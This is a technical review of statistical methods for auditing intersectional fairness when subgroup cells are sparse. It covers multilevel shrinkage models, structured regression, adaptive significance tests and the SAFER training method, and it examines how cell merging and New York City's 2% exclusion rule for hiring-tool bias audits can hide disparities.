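Health researchers often use a method called *multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* (MAIHDA). "Discriminatory accuracy" refers to how well group membership predicts a person's outcome, not to discrimination. In the version that matters here, the model for a yes-or-no outcome is

log odds in a cell = baseline + one effect for each attribute value + the cell's own departure.

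The first two terms give an additive prediction. If women and minority applicants both have lower selection rates, these terms predict an even lower rate for minority women. The model estimates them from everyone in the dataset, so the prediction can be fairly precise even for a small cell. The last term captures any effect specific to the combination, and the model shrinks it towards zero, more strongly in smaller cells. Foulds and colleagues' hierarchical model and Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression also borrow information across cells.

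Leckie and colleagues illustrate the difference with reading scores for 5,451 German students, which Keller and colleagues had divided into 40 groups. One group, 14 non-immigrant boys whose parents had high-status jobs but no university entrance certificate, averaged 463. Pooling towards the overall mean of 478 gives 468, while pooling towards the additive prediction of 505 gives 497. The second estimate gives the group's own average a weight of only 18%, which amounts to treating most of its 42-point shortfall from the additive prediction as chance. If these boys do fare worse than their separate characteristics suggest, the estimate hides most of that extra disadvantage.

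The additive prediction is usually a sensible target. According to Leckie and colleagues, additive effects account for 60% to 95% of the variation between groups in most published applications. Their formulas show that MAIHDA estimates are generally more accurate than plain averages, particularly for small groups. However, the formulas favour MAIHDA by assuming that the additive model with random departures is correct and that its variances are known. Most of the published applications also concern outcomes such as health and school results, and an automated hiring system could produce a less additive pattern.

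A multilevel model that leaves out real effects can also wrongly flag groups as different. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* (Bell, Holman and Jones, 2019) simulated 288 groups, with 100 datasets for each scenario and sample size. When no group truly differed from the others, separate estimates flagged about 5% of groups as significantly different, while the multilevel model flagged none. When the model left out an interaction between income and age that was present in the data, the model wrongly flagged 0.4% of groups in samples of 10,000 people and 1.8% in samples of 100,000.

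These errors occur because the omitted interaction increases the estimated between-cell variance, so the model shrinks every group less, including groups that the interaction doesn't affect. Bell and colleagues suggest adding two-way interactions, then three-way ones, until no variance between groups remains. Even with the omission, the multilevel model produced fewer false alarms than separate estimates. But these percentages measure only false alarms, and strong shrinkage can hide real disparities.

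### Seven methods on 192 groups

Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022) ran a broader test in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*. They simulated a rare outcome affecting about 3% of people and a common one affecting about 15%, each in one version with only categorical characteristics and one that included continuous ones. Six characteristics divided the people into 192 groups, and the simulated risks included interactions between some of these characteristics. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of the four scenarios at sample sizes of 2,000, 5,000, 50,000 and 200,000.

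The study compared seven methods that allow for interactions: MAIHDA, raw group rates, a regression with every possible interaction, and four methods based on decision trees. The benchmarks were a regression with no interactions and one with exactly the true interactions, which no real analyst could know. Accuracy was measured by the average absolute error across the 192 groups, weighting small and large groups equally, divided by the overall rate of the outcome.

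In samples of at least 50,000 people (about 260 per group at that minimum), almost every method that allowed for interactions was more accurate than the regression without them. The clear exception was CART, a decision-tree method that often found no splits and gave all 192 groups the same estimate. In the smaller samples, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the seven methods, but no more accurate than the regression without interactions. Raw group rates were among the least accurate. With 2,000 people, the regression with every interaction failed to produce a solution in 83% of runs for the common outcome with categorical characteristics.

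A follow-up simulation separated bias from variance by using the same set of true risks in all 1,000 runs. The table gives results for the common outcome, in percentage points. The sampling error is the standard deviation of the estimates in the median group.

| Method | Sampling error, 2,000 people | Sampling error, 5,000 people | Largest bias, 2,000 people | Largest bias, 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
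| Raw group rates | 13.1 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Regression, no interactions | 2.2 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| MAIHDA | 2.4 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Regression, correct interactions | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

MAIHDA did well in small samples because it cut sampling error by more than 80% compared with raw rates, by shrinking each group's departure from the additive prediction nearly to zero. For at least one group, the estimate was wrong by about 12 percentage points on average, when only 15% of the population had the outcome. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 hardly reduced that error.

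MAIHDA improved more when the outcome affected about half the population, because each group provided more information. Its largest bias fell from 22 to 18 points between the two sample sizes, while the largest bias of the regression without interactions stayed at about 56. This supports Mahendran and colleagues' preference for MAIHDA, which can capture interactions better as data accumulate. But in an audit with about ten people per cell, its estimates are mostly what the single-attribute effects predict.

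The two methods can also give different estimates on real data. Using a US health survey of 9,576 people, Mahendran and colleagues estimated how common high blood pressure was among Black men aged 60 or over with incomes above the poverty line. The regression without interactions gave 76.5%, and MAIHDA gave 65.3%. The true figure is unknown, so we can't tell which estimate was closer.

### Additive and non-additive discrimination

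Pooling towards an additive prediction is most likely to mislead when a harm affects a combination of attributes and little else, as Crenshaw described. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, used synthetic data to ask whether fairness metrics detect this kind of discrimination. With two attributes, they measure the non-additive part of a disparity as

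interaction = rate for Black women − rate for white women − rate for Black men + rate for white men.

The result is zero when the effects of race and sex simply add up. The following invented selection rates show the difference.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Non-additive | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | −20 points |

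Both employers have a lowest impact ratio of 0.6 and an epsilon of 0.51. An auditor can't distinguish them with a metric that compares only the best-treated and worst-treated cells, even with unlimited data.

Kanubala and Valera generated five datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each: one without bias, one with bias by a single attribute, one with additive bias, one with only an interaction, and one with both additive bias and an interaction. They tested four metrics, including two ratio-based metrics and the size-weighted score from Kearns and colleagues. All four gave higher values for additive bias than for the interaction alone, and the highest values when both were present. The metrics also rose steadily as the researchers strengthened the interaction, so they responded to non-additive discrimination but couldn't separate it from additive discrimination.

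The evidence for greater sensitivity to additive bias is weaker. Kanubala and Valera drew each dataset only once, so they could not measure how much the scores varied by chance. They also chose different bias strengths for the datasets, which makes the scores hard to compare. Their interaction term changes the outcome only for Black women, but this also changes the average outcome for women and for Black applicants. Their definition of purely intersectional discrimination requires both of those single-attribute effects to be zero.

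They also report that all four metrics were near zero on the unbiased dataset. This doesn't show that the metrics avoid false alarms, because the researchers had rescaled each metric so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0, whatever its raw value, and its highest became 1. When they trained classifiers and tested them on a quarter of each dataset, some metrics showed a disparity in the unbiased one. Chance could explain that, since with four cells of about 625 people and a true rate of 50% in each, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 4 points on average.

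The datasets had about 2,500 people in each cell, so the experiment did not test sparse cells. Estimating an interaction takes more data than comparing two cells because it combines the noise of four rates instead of two. With rates near 50%, the standard error of the interaction is 2 points for cells of 2,500 people and 20 points for cells of 25. If only six Black women applied, their cell alone would contribute a standard error of 20 points. A 20-point interaction like the one in the invented example would then be no larger than its standard error, and partial pooling towards the additive prediction would remove most of it.

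## Experiments on real datasets: model-based estimates and significance tests

The true rates are unknown in real datasets, so researchers test estimation methods in two other ways. Some treat a large dataset as the whole population, draw small samples from it, and compare each sample's estimates with the rates in the full data. Others split a dataset at random many times and check whether a method reaches the same conclusion about a group each time.

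Both designs keep the disparities found in real data, which a simulation may get wrong, but each has a weakness. The full dataset gives reliable rates only for cells that are large in it. The smallest cell in the Adult census data has 5 people, so even the full data contain little information about that group, and a 1% sample would miss it about 95% of the time. Repeated splits measure whether a method is consistent, but a consistent method can still be wrong. For example, a test that never reported a disparity would give the same result on every split.

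### A hierarchical model with 1% of the data

An early study of this kind, by Foulds and colleagues, estimated epsilon on two datasets. Adult has 16 cells in their version (two genders, four race categories, and US or other nationality). COMPAS has 8 cells, by gender and race. It contains the predictions of a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and whether each person reoffended within two years.

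Their hierarchical logistic regression works as follows:

1. Each attribute value, such as female or Black, has an effect on the log odds of the outcome. Adding these effects to a baseline gives a prediction for every cell, including cells with nobody in the sample.
2. Each cell's own log odds, γ, can depart from this prediction. The departures follow a normal distribution, and the model learns its standard deviation from the data, starting from a prior that favours small values.
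3. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−γ) turns the log odds into a probability.
4. The software draws many plausible sets of these values, given the data, and averages the resulting probabilities within each cell.
5. Epsilon is the largest absolute log ratio between the averaged probabilities.

The first two steps have the same structure as MAIHDA, so the estimate for a large cell can differ from the additive prediction, while the estimate for an empty cell equals it.

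Foulds and colleagues tested the method with little data by drawing ten bootstrap samples of each size from each dataset. The smallest were 1% of the full size, at most 488 people for Adult and 72 for COMPAS. The table gives the average distance between the epsilon estimated from these samples and a reference value from the full data.

| Method | Error in epsilon, Adult | Error in epsilon, COMPAS |
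|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Logistic regression, single best fit | 1.367 | 0.901 |
| Logistic regression, fully Bayesian | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Neural network, fully Bayesian | 2.210 | 0.884 |
| Weighted average of all models | 1.489 | 0.835 |

Smoothing removed about two-thirds of the raw error on Adult, and the hierarchical model roughly halved what was left. On COMPAS, smoothing helped only slightly, and fully Bayesian logistic regression did best. It has the same additive effects as the hierarchical model but no departures from them for individual cells, and it averages over many plausible fits instead of using one. With 72 people or fewer, the hierarchical model's extra flexibility apparently added more error through noise than it removed.

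Even the best epsilon estimates had errors that are large in practice. Epsilon is a log ratio, so an error of 2.105 means the estimated ratio between two cells is wrong by a factor of about 8, and an error of 0.341 means a factor of 1.4. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an epsilon of 0.223, so the hierarchical model's typical error on Adult was larger than the difference between equal treatment and the four-fifths threshold. The size-weighted score was much easier to estimate, with an error below 0.03 even from raw counts, because it gives small cells little weight.

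Foulds and colleagues used the median of the full-size estimates from all the methods as the reference value, so a method scores well partly by agreeing with the others. The raw-count error is finite, which suggests that the calculation left out or capped samples in which a zero count made epsilon infinite. Ten samples are too few to separate methods with similar errors.

In a second experiment, Foulds and colleagues avoided the problem of the reference value by simulating data for which they could calculate the true epsilon. They kept the real cell sizes, drew new risk scores for the people in each cell from a normal distribution, and labelled everyone above a cut-off as high risk. The hierarchical model and the weighted average of all models came closest to the true epsilon overall. Estimates from raw counts were accurate in some cases and far off in others.

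That experiment also supported computing epsilon once, from averaged probabilities. When the researchers instead computed epsilon for every plausible set of probabilities and took the median, the result was sometimes far from the truth. On the artificial Adult data, the smoothed model's distribution of epsilon did not include the true value, although the same model's estimate from averaged probabilities was accurate. A Bayesian interval for epsilon may therefore not contain the best estimate.

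Foulds and colleagues recommend the hierarchical model because it is dependable. They compared how well each method predicted outcome rates in held-out data, across eight combinations of dataset, type of outcome and amount of training data. The hierarchical model was the only method that beat both raw and smoothed counts in all eight. Fully Bayesian logistic regression predicted better than the hierarchical model in seven, but did worse than raw counts in the eighth. These results suggest that additive effects explain most of the differences between cells in these two datasets, but that assuming purely additive effects occasionally leads to poor predictions.

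Small samples also made it hard to tell whether an algorithm widens the disparities already in the data. The researchers subtracted the epsilon of actual reoffending from the epsilon of the COMPAS predictions. With little data, some methods gave a positive difference and others a negative one. With all the data, every method gave a positive difference, and the hierarchical model's estimate was about 0.5. A difference of that size means that the largest ratio between cells was about 1.6 times as large in the predictions as in the recorded outcomes.

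### Structured regression on hospital admissions

Herlihy and colleagues had a larger dataset, so they could compare each cell's estimate with a more reliable reference value. They used a quarter of the diabetes records to train a model that predicts readmission, and treated the remaining 73,988 admissions as the population. They imagined a hospital that refers the 20% of patients with the highest scores. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions, keeping each cell's share fixed, and estimated six metrics for all 32 cells.

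Their structured regression predicts the metric itself from a description of each cell. The description includes 42 yes-or-no indicators: one for each of the 32 cells, four for race, four for age band and two for gender. It also includes seven averages that might explain a difference between cells, such as the number of hospital stays in the previous year and the share of patients whom the hospital readmitted. The regression chooses its coefficients to minimise

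Σ over cells of [(predicted value − raw value)² ÷ variance of the raw value] + λ × Σ|coefficients|.

Dividing by the variance gives large cells more influence. The second term, called a *lasso* penalty, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If λ is zero, the cell indicators reproduce the raw values. If λ is very large, every cell gets the same weighted average. Between these extremes, the estimate for a small cell draws on data from cells that share its race, age band or gender.

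The penalty treats small cells much more severely than large ones. Write s² for the variance of a single patient's result, so that a cell of n people has variance s²/n. If the other coefficients are held fixed, minimising the formula for one cell's own coefficient gives zero unless the cell differs from the shared prediction by more than

λs² ÷ (2n).

If this cut-off is 2 percentage points for a cell of 150 people, it is 50 points for a cell of 6. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 will therefore almost always come from the shared effects, and what the hospital did with these patients will hardly affect it.

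Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by *cross-validation*. They divide the patients into ten parts, fit the regression on nine, measure the error on the tenth, and repeat for each part and each candidate λ. A cell of six patients cannot appear in all ten parts, so the smallest cells have little influence on the choice. But in a check on selection rates over 100 samples, the λ with the lowest error was about the same for small and large cells.

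The comparison covered four other methods:

- Raw rates use only the people in the cell.
- The James–Stein estimator moves every cell the same fraction of the way towards the overall average.
- Empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling, moves small cells further than large ones.
- Model-based metrics, an earlier Bayesian method, models the distribution of the system's scores and derives every metric from it.

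Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were all substantially more accurate than raw rates and model-based metrics, especially in cells of 25 people or fewer. When the hospital refers 20% of patients, a raw selection rate from a cell of six has a standard error of 16 points, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The three best methods performed similarly, though structured regression tended to do best in small cells and empirical Bayes was marginally ahead in large ones. Borrowing information from other cells therefore mattered much more than the method used to borrow it.

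Herlihy and colleagues prefer structured regression mainly because it provides confidence intervals. They knew of no standard way to calculate them for the other two methods. Ordinary intervals would be too narrow because lasso estimates are biased on purpose, so the team uses a bootstrap method designed for the lasso. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than those around the raw rates. Intervals from model-based metrics were even narrower but missed the true value too often.

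A 20% reduction in interval width is modest. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the same reduction would take 56% more people (1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56). At best, a cell of six becomes about as informative as a cell of nine. The coverage figures are averages over all 32 cells, so the interval for a cell with an unusually high or low rate could miss the true rate most of the time without changing the average much.

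Herlihy and colleagues also corrected the intervals around raw rates by estimating the variance of a single result from all cells together and dividing it by each cell's size. These intervals had close to the right coverage, whereas intervals that used each cell's own variance, or a bootstrap within the cell, contained the true value far too rarely. In the hiring example, where the employer rejected all six applicants in the small cell, the pooled variance gives a standard error of about 18 points instead of zero. The method requires no regression, but it assumes that decisions vary about equally in every cell.

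*SureMap*, a later method for the same task, is also based on the idea that cells with shared attributes should have similar values. *SureMap* (2024) reports that the method always matched strong earlier methods and clearly beat them in some intersectional settings. It can also combine evaluation data from several clients, which improved accuracy in every setting tested, even with only one additional dataset. It could therefore improve estimates for small cells when several organisations use similar systems.

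### Inconclusive false negative rates

Structured regression still gave wide, overlapping intervals for the false negative rate in most cells. Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether adding race, age and gender to a regression explained the differences between cells better than a single overall value, and whether these attributes still helped once the regression included the clinical averages.

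| Metric | p-value for race, age and gender | p-value after clinical averages |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| False positive rate | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Accuracy | below 0.001 | 0.005 |
| False negative rate | 0.473 | 0.735 |

Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the samples behind the last row were too small to settle the question, and they explicitly reject the reading that the model performs equally well for all groups. The false positive and false negative rates come from the same model, patients and test, and the main difference is the number of people who count towards each. If 11% of patients returned to hospital, about 4,450 people in each sample contribute to the false positive rate and only 550 to the false negative rate. Nearly half the cells have fewer than 25 patients, which at that rate means about three readmissions or fewer per cell.

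The accuracy comparison also tends to make raw false negative rates look more accurate than they are. It measures error only where an estimate is defined, so the raw method's error excludes cells without readmitted patients, where the method fails completely.

These tests can also give false positives. The researchers checked them on four sets of artificial results with a known structure. The test for an interaction between age and race correctly detected one when it was present and found none when the two effects were additive. But it also gave a p-value below 0.001 when the differences between cells depended only on the average number of diagnoses. A probable reason is that the regression used sample averages, which only approximate the averages that generated the results.

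Herlihy and colleagues compared the word error rates of speech recognition systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. The word error rate is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. When they treated clips as independent, Black men had the highest error rates, followed by Black women, white men and white women. The regression pulled the estimates for Black men and white women towards the average, and did so more strongly when they counted speakers instead of clips, because 105 speakers provide much less information than 4,282 clips.

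Pulling in the extreme estimates is reasonable if they are partly noise, but it also makes the systems look somewhat better for the group they serve worst. Herlihy and colleagues point out that the lack of a significant speaker-level interaction between race and gender does not rule one out.

### A test that adapts to group size

Unlike the regression studies, which try to improve the estimate for a small cell, Ferrara and colleagues test only whether a group's selection rate differs from everyone else's. They use the Wald test when there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group, and otherwise a Bayesian test with a flat prior. For the Bayesian test, the software draws many plausible pairs of rates given the counts, subtracts one rate from the other in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. It reports a violation if this interval excludes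 zero.

Four groups from the Adult data show how the branches differ. Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between a group's rate of high-income predictions and the rate for everyone else.

| Group | People | Wald 95% interval | Bayesian 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
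| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

With two girls, neither predicted to have a high income, the Wald and bootstrap intervals are identical. They are barely a point wide and would count as overwhelming evidence. The Bayesian interval covers most of the possible range, as it should. By the third row, the methods nearly agree.

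The choice of prior affects the results for the smallest groups. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with priors based on the training data, the upper end of the girls' interval fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 3.7. With the strongest of these priors, the upper end was zero to three decimal places, so data from two people would almost have been enough to indicate a violation, even though almost all of the evidence would have come from the prior.

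The exact switching point makes little difference once the minimum count is at least 10. Ferrara and colleagues counted the violations in all groups over 20 random splits of Adult, using minimum counts from 1 to 1,000. The total was 1,159 with a minimum of 1 and stayed between 1,096 and 1,098 for every minimum from 10 upwards. Since a minimum of 1,000 sends nearly all small and medium groups to the Bayesian branch, an auditor could use that branch throughout, and the only drawback would be longer computing time. The extra 62 violations at the lowest setting are probably false alarms from the Wald test. Even that setting sends cells with a zero count to the Bayesian branch, so the total excludes the Wald test's worst cases.

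### Verdicts across repeated splits

In their main experiment, Ferrara and colleagues randomly split COMPAS and Adult 20 times, each time training a model on two-thirds of the records and auditing it on the rest. They compared their test with a fixed threshold that flags any gap above 10 points, using groups defined by race, age, sex and every combination of these.

The threshold often gave different results on different splits. In one small COMPAS group, it flagged a violation in roughly half the splits, while the significance test never found one. In a larger group, the threshold results varied just as much, but the test found a violation in every split. The two methods also disagreed consistently on some groups. The threshold flagged some small groups in every split even though their intervals included zero, and it missed a large Adult group whose gap was below 10 points but statistically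 significant.

The test's verdict also changed with the split for at least one Adult group. Consistent verdicts are easier to get in a small group because the test has so little power there that it will usually find nothing, whatever the true gap. The result is good evidence that a fixed threshold is unreliable in small groups, but it cannot show that the test's steady verdict of "no violation" was correct. The splits are also not independent experiments, because any two test sets share about a third of their people on average.

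A violation in these data means only that selection rates differ, and an auditor still has to judge whether the difference is unfair. On Adult, for example, the model predicts income, and people under 18 rarely earn more than $50,000. The 1,097 violations on Adult come to about 55 per split, out of at most 89 groups. Testing 89 groups at the 5% level would produce four or five false alarms if no rates differed, so most of the violations are real differences.

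The intervals were wider when Ferrara and colleagues repeated the analysis for equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates and so depends only on actual positives. No single cut-off on the size-weighted score could reproduce the test's results.

### Measuring significant excess

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses the *significant excess*, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a disparity's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Unlike a verdict of violation or no violation, it indicates how large the disparity is.

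Given the intervals in the table above and the branch that applies to each group, the excess is 9.7 points for Black people, 11.5 for white women over 65, and zero for the two girls and the twelve men. The paper averages these values over all groups to get one score for a model.

This average can rank models audited on the same data, but comparing it across datasets is misleading. A smaller test set widens the intervals and lowers the score, even if the model treats people as before. Adding many tiny groups also lowers it, because each usually contributes a zero.

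### Training with a significance gate

The same paper proposes a training method called SAFER. Training normally minimises prediction error. A common way to reduce disparities is to add a penalty for every gap between groups, which in sparse data leads the model to correct gaps that are only noise. SAFER adjusts the penalty in four steps:

1. It counts each person as selected or rejected on a smooth but steep scale around the decision threshold, because training needs quantities that change gradually.
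2. From these counts, it computes a likelihood-ratio statistic for each group, which measures the evidence for a gap.
3. It uses the statistic to estimate how large a gap noise could explain, and penalises mainly the part of the gap above that level. While it updates the model, it treats this level as fixed, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by making the estimate look more uncertain.
4. It adds a very small penalty for all groups, whatever the evidence, because the main penalty fades as a gap approaches the cut-off.

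The main comparison uses *log loss* to measure how well each method predicts after it has cut the average excess in false negative rates roughly in half. Log loss rises when a model gives low probabilities to what actually happened. A model that predicts 50% every time scores 0.693. The plain penalty in the table squares every gap without accounting for uncertainty.

| Dataset | Groups | Positive cases per group | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, plain penalty |
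|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 228 | 4.9 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 35.5 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 32 | 10.9 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 285 | 11.6 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ACS health coverage | 71 | 103.5 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

The third column divides all positive training cases by the number of groups. The groups overlap, so the average group has more positive cases than this. SAFER had the lowest log loss on every dataset, including in comparisons with five other methods. Its lead was clearest on Adult, which had the least data per group. On German Credit, the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers picked each method's best setting from its test results, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. Reducing disparities on Adult also increased log loss. In a smaller set of runs, the model without any fairness penalty had a log loss of 0.334.

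German Credit gives the best evidence for the gate, the rule in step 3 that withholds the penalty until the data justify it. Without a fairness penalty, the model had an average of only 0.3 significant gaps among 31 groups. As the researchers increased the weight on fairness, SAFER's log loss stayed at about 0.53. Without the gate, it rose to 0.69, which is no better than predicting 50% every time, so the penalty removed all of the model's predictive value to close gaps that the data could not distinguish from chance.

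On the other two datasets in this experiment, removing the gate made no difference on COMPAS and mattered on Adult only at high fairness weights. The researchers had expected the gate to help more, because only some groups had significant gaps and the gate should have directed the model's effort to those groups. The smooth counting in step 1 mattered more. At the same low excess on Adult, log loss was 0.43 with smooth counting and 0.57 without it. The competing penalties in the table use raw probabilities instead, so part of SAFER's lead comes from better counting rather than from how it handles uncertainty.

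In a related experiment, the researchers trained on Adult with the Wald statistic in place of the likelihood-ratio statistic. A few tiny groups with rates near 0 or 1, and therefore estimated variances at or near zero, made up only 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty. The final models were still only modestly worse than SAFER's, and under strong penalties there was little difference.

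Holding back the penalty could leave real harms in small groups uncorrected. The researchers tested this on artificial data in which 24 cells had a true gap of 15 points, and 12 of those cells had only about six positive training cases each. In these 12 cells, the plain penalty cut the average measured gap by 9.0 points in the training data but only 3.7 in new data, a clear sign that it was fitting noise. SAFER cut the gap by 9.8 points in the training data and 7.1 in new data, at a similar log loss.

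The small groups therefore benefited even though the gate withheld most of their penalty. This is probably because larger cells had the same kind of gap and the model was not given each person's cell, so correcting one group helped the others. A small group with a problem that larger cells did not share might not benefit in this way. The improvement also came with a large increase in log loss, from 0.356 to 0.457.

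### What a non-significant result means

An auditor learns more from a non-significant result when the test had a higher chance of detecting a real gap. Suppose an auditor thinks a group is equally likely to have a 15-point gap or none, and the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the gap exists despite a non-significant result. The detection rates come from another artificial experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*.

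| Positive cases in the group | Chance of detecting the gap | Probability of a gap after a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 49% |
| 30 | 52% | 34% |
| 120 | 95% | 5% |

A nonsignificant result from 120 cases is strong evidence against a gap of that size, but one from five cases should barely change the auditor's opinion, because the test would probably be nonsignificant whether or not the gap existed.

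Statistical significance is also a poor guide to which disparities are largest. Roy and colleagues examined 15 attributes in synthetic data for 16 diseases and counted how often each attribute showed a significant gap in error rates. The rank correlation between this count and the size of the gap was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the data could have detected. An auditor who reports only significant results will therefore tend to report the attributes with the most data, and may omit larger gaps in smaller groups.

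The far end of the interval is often more informative than the test result. The twelve Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 have a significant excess of zero, but their interval extends to a disadvantage of 17.6 points. The interval for Black people, who have a clear violation, ends at 13.0. The men may therefore be treated equally, or they may be treated worse than any group the test flagged.

When a group is too small for any statistical answer, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the system makes decisions: its rules, the features it uses, how a protected attribute could influence the outcome, and documented practice. If the employer in the hiring example rejected all six applicants because of the same screening question, an auditor can ask whether that question is relevant to the job, which does not depend on how many people applied.

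## Audits of deployed systems: merging cells and requiring minimum counts

Auditors of deployed systems often handle sparse cells by merging them into a larger group, combining records from many jobs or employers, or leaving out cells below a minimum size. These methods don't require a statistical model and are easy to explain and write into law, but each can hide the disparity the auditor is looking for.

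### What merging hides

Suppose an employer selects 30% of its majority applicants. Two minority groups, A and B, have 20 applicants each. The employer selects 2 people from group A (10%) and 10 from group B (50%). The auditor considers both cells too small to report and merges them into an "other" group, which has 12 selections out of 40, or 30%. The impact ratio between "other" and the majority is 1, although group A's selection rate is a third of the majority's.

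The merged rate is an average weighted by group size:

merged rate = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂).

The rate for "other" can therefore change when the employer's behaviour does not. If 10 people from group A and 30 from group B apply the next year, and the employer selects the same share of each group as before, the rate for "other" rises to 40%. An auditor would see an improvement even though neither group's selection rate had changed.

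Merging does reduce noise. At a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for a cell of 20 and 7 for a group of 40. The cost is bias, because the estimate for each group moves halfway towards the other. For two cells of equal size n with rates near p, merging lowers the mean squared error only if the true gap between them is smaller than

√(2p(1 − p)/n),

which is the standard error of the difference between the two cells. That limit is about 14 points for cells of 20 and 5 points for cells of 200. Merging can be a reasonable choice for tiny groups with similar rates, but the auditor doesn't know in advance whether the rates are similar.

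Comparing the cells with each other can sometimes show that they should not be merged. In the example, an exact test of each cell against the majority's 30% rate finds no significant difference. But if the 12 selections had fallen at random among the 40 applicants, a split as uneven as 2 and 10 would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the two groups should not share an estimate. With 5 people in each cell, this comparison would rarely detect a difference, so finding none would be weak evidence that merging is safe.

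A better reason to merge groups is that the same mechanism affects them. For example, if a résumé filter marks down foreign degrees, an auditor could sensibly combine applicants with foreign degrees from several small ethnic groups. The groups in an "other" category often have only their small size in common.

The auditor should also decide which cells to merge before seeing the results. Five small cells can be grouped in 52 ways, from all separate to all merged, and someone who has seen the selection rates can probably find a grouping that passes. Publishing the original counts next to the merged rate would let readers check the choice.

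### The 2% exclusion in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's *Bias Audit* rule requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 intersectional cells. For tools that score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

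The auditor may, but need not, leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data, according to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (*Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). An auditor who does so must justify the exclusion in the published summary and still give the category's number of applicants and selection or scoring rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. The department has set no standard for statistical significance, and the law does not require employers to act on an audit's results.

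A group's share of the data is a poor guide to the precision of its estimated selection rate. In an audit of 500 people, a group making up 2% has 10 people, and a selection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points. In an audit of one million, the same share is 20,000 people, and the margin is 0.7 points. The 2% cut-off corresponds to a 10-point margin only when the dataset has about 4,850 people.

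The rule includes two invented audits that illustrate the problem. The larger has 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could exclude any cell with 51 or fewer. Three cells qualify for exclusion: Native American men (24), Native American women (17) and Pacific Islander women (32). The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

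The smaller example has 168 applicants, with between 4 and 20 people in each cell. Every cell holds at least 2% of the applicants, so the auditor can't exclude any. Ten of the 14 intersectional ratios are below 0.8. Yet a chi-squared test, which measures how far all 14 scoring rates depart from a common rate, gives a statistic of 11.9, when equal treatment would give about 13 on average. The city's example of a compliant audit therefore fails the four-fifths rule in most cells, although the differences between cells are no larger than chance would typically produce.

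Small cells can also distort other groups' ratios. Three of the four Pacific Islander men in this example scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the benchmark would have risen to 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1 to about 0.75.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 audits in total. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

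Comparisons by sex involve only two groups, usually large ones, so they should produce the fewest false alarms. Gerchick and colleagues found that 41% of the sets of results with low ratios included a non-white group whose rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern. Noise in small cells could explain the lack of a pattern, but so could real disparities that differ from tool to tool. The law does not require the confidence intervals that would help distinguish these explanations.

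The study does not tabulate cell sizes, but it reports that audits often had very few or no Native American or Pacific Islander applicants, and that auditors frequently used the 2% exclusion for these two groups. For an earlier study, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 13 different audit reports. The reports omitted an average of 20% of impact ratios because of the 2% exclusion, mostly for Indigenous groups. A complete audit has 23 ratios (2 by sex, 7 by race and 14 for combinations), and leaving out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders everywhere would remove 6 of them, or 26%. The 20% average therefore suggests that many audits left out both groups entirely.

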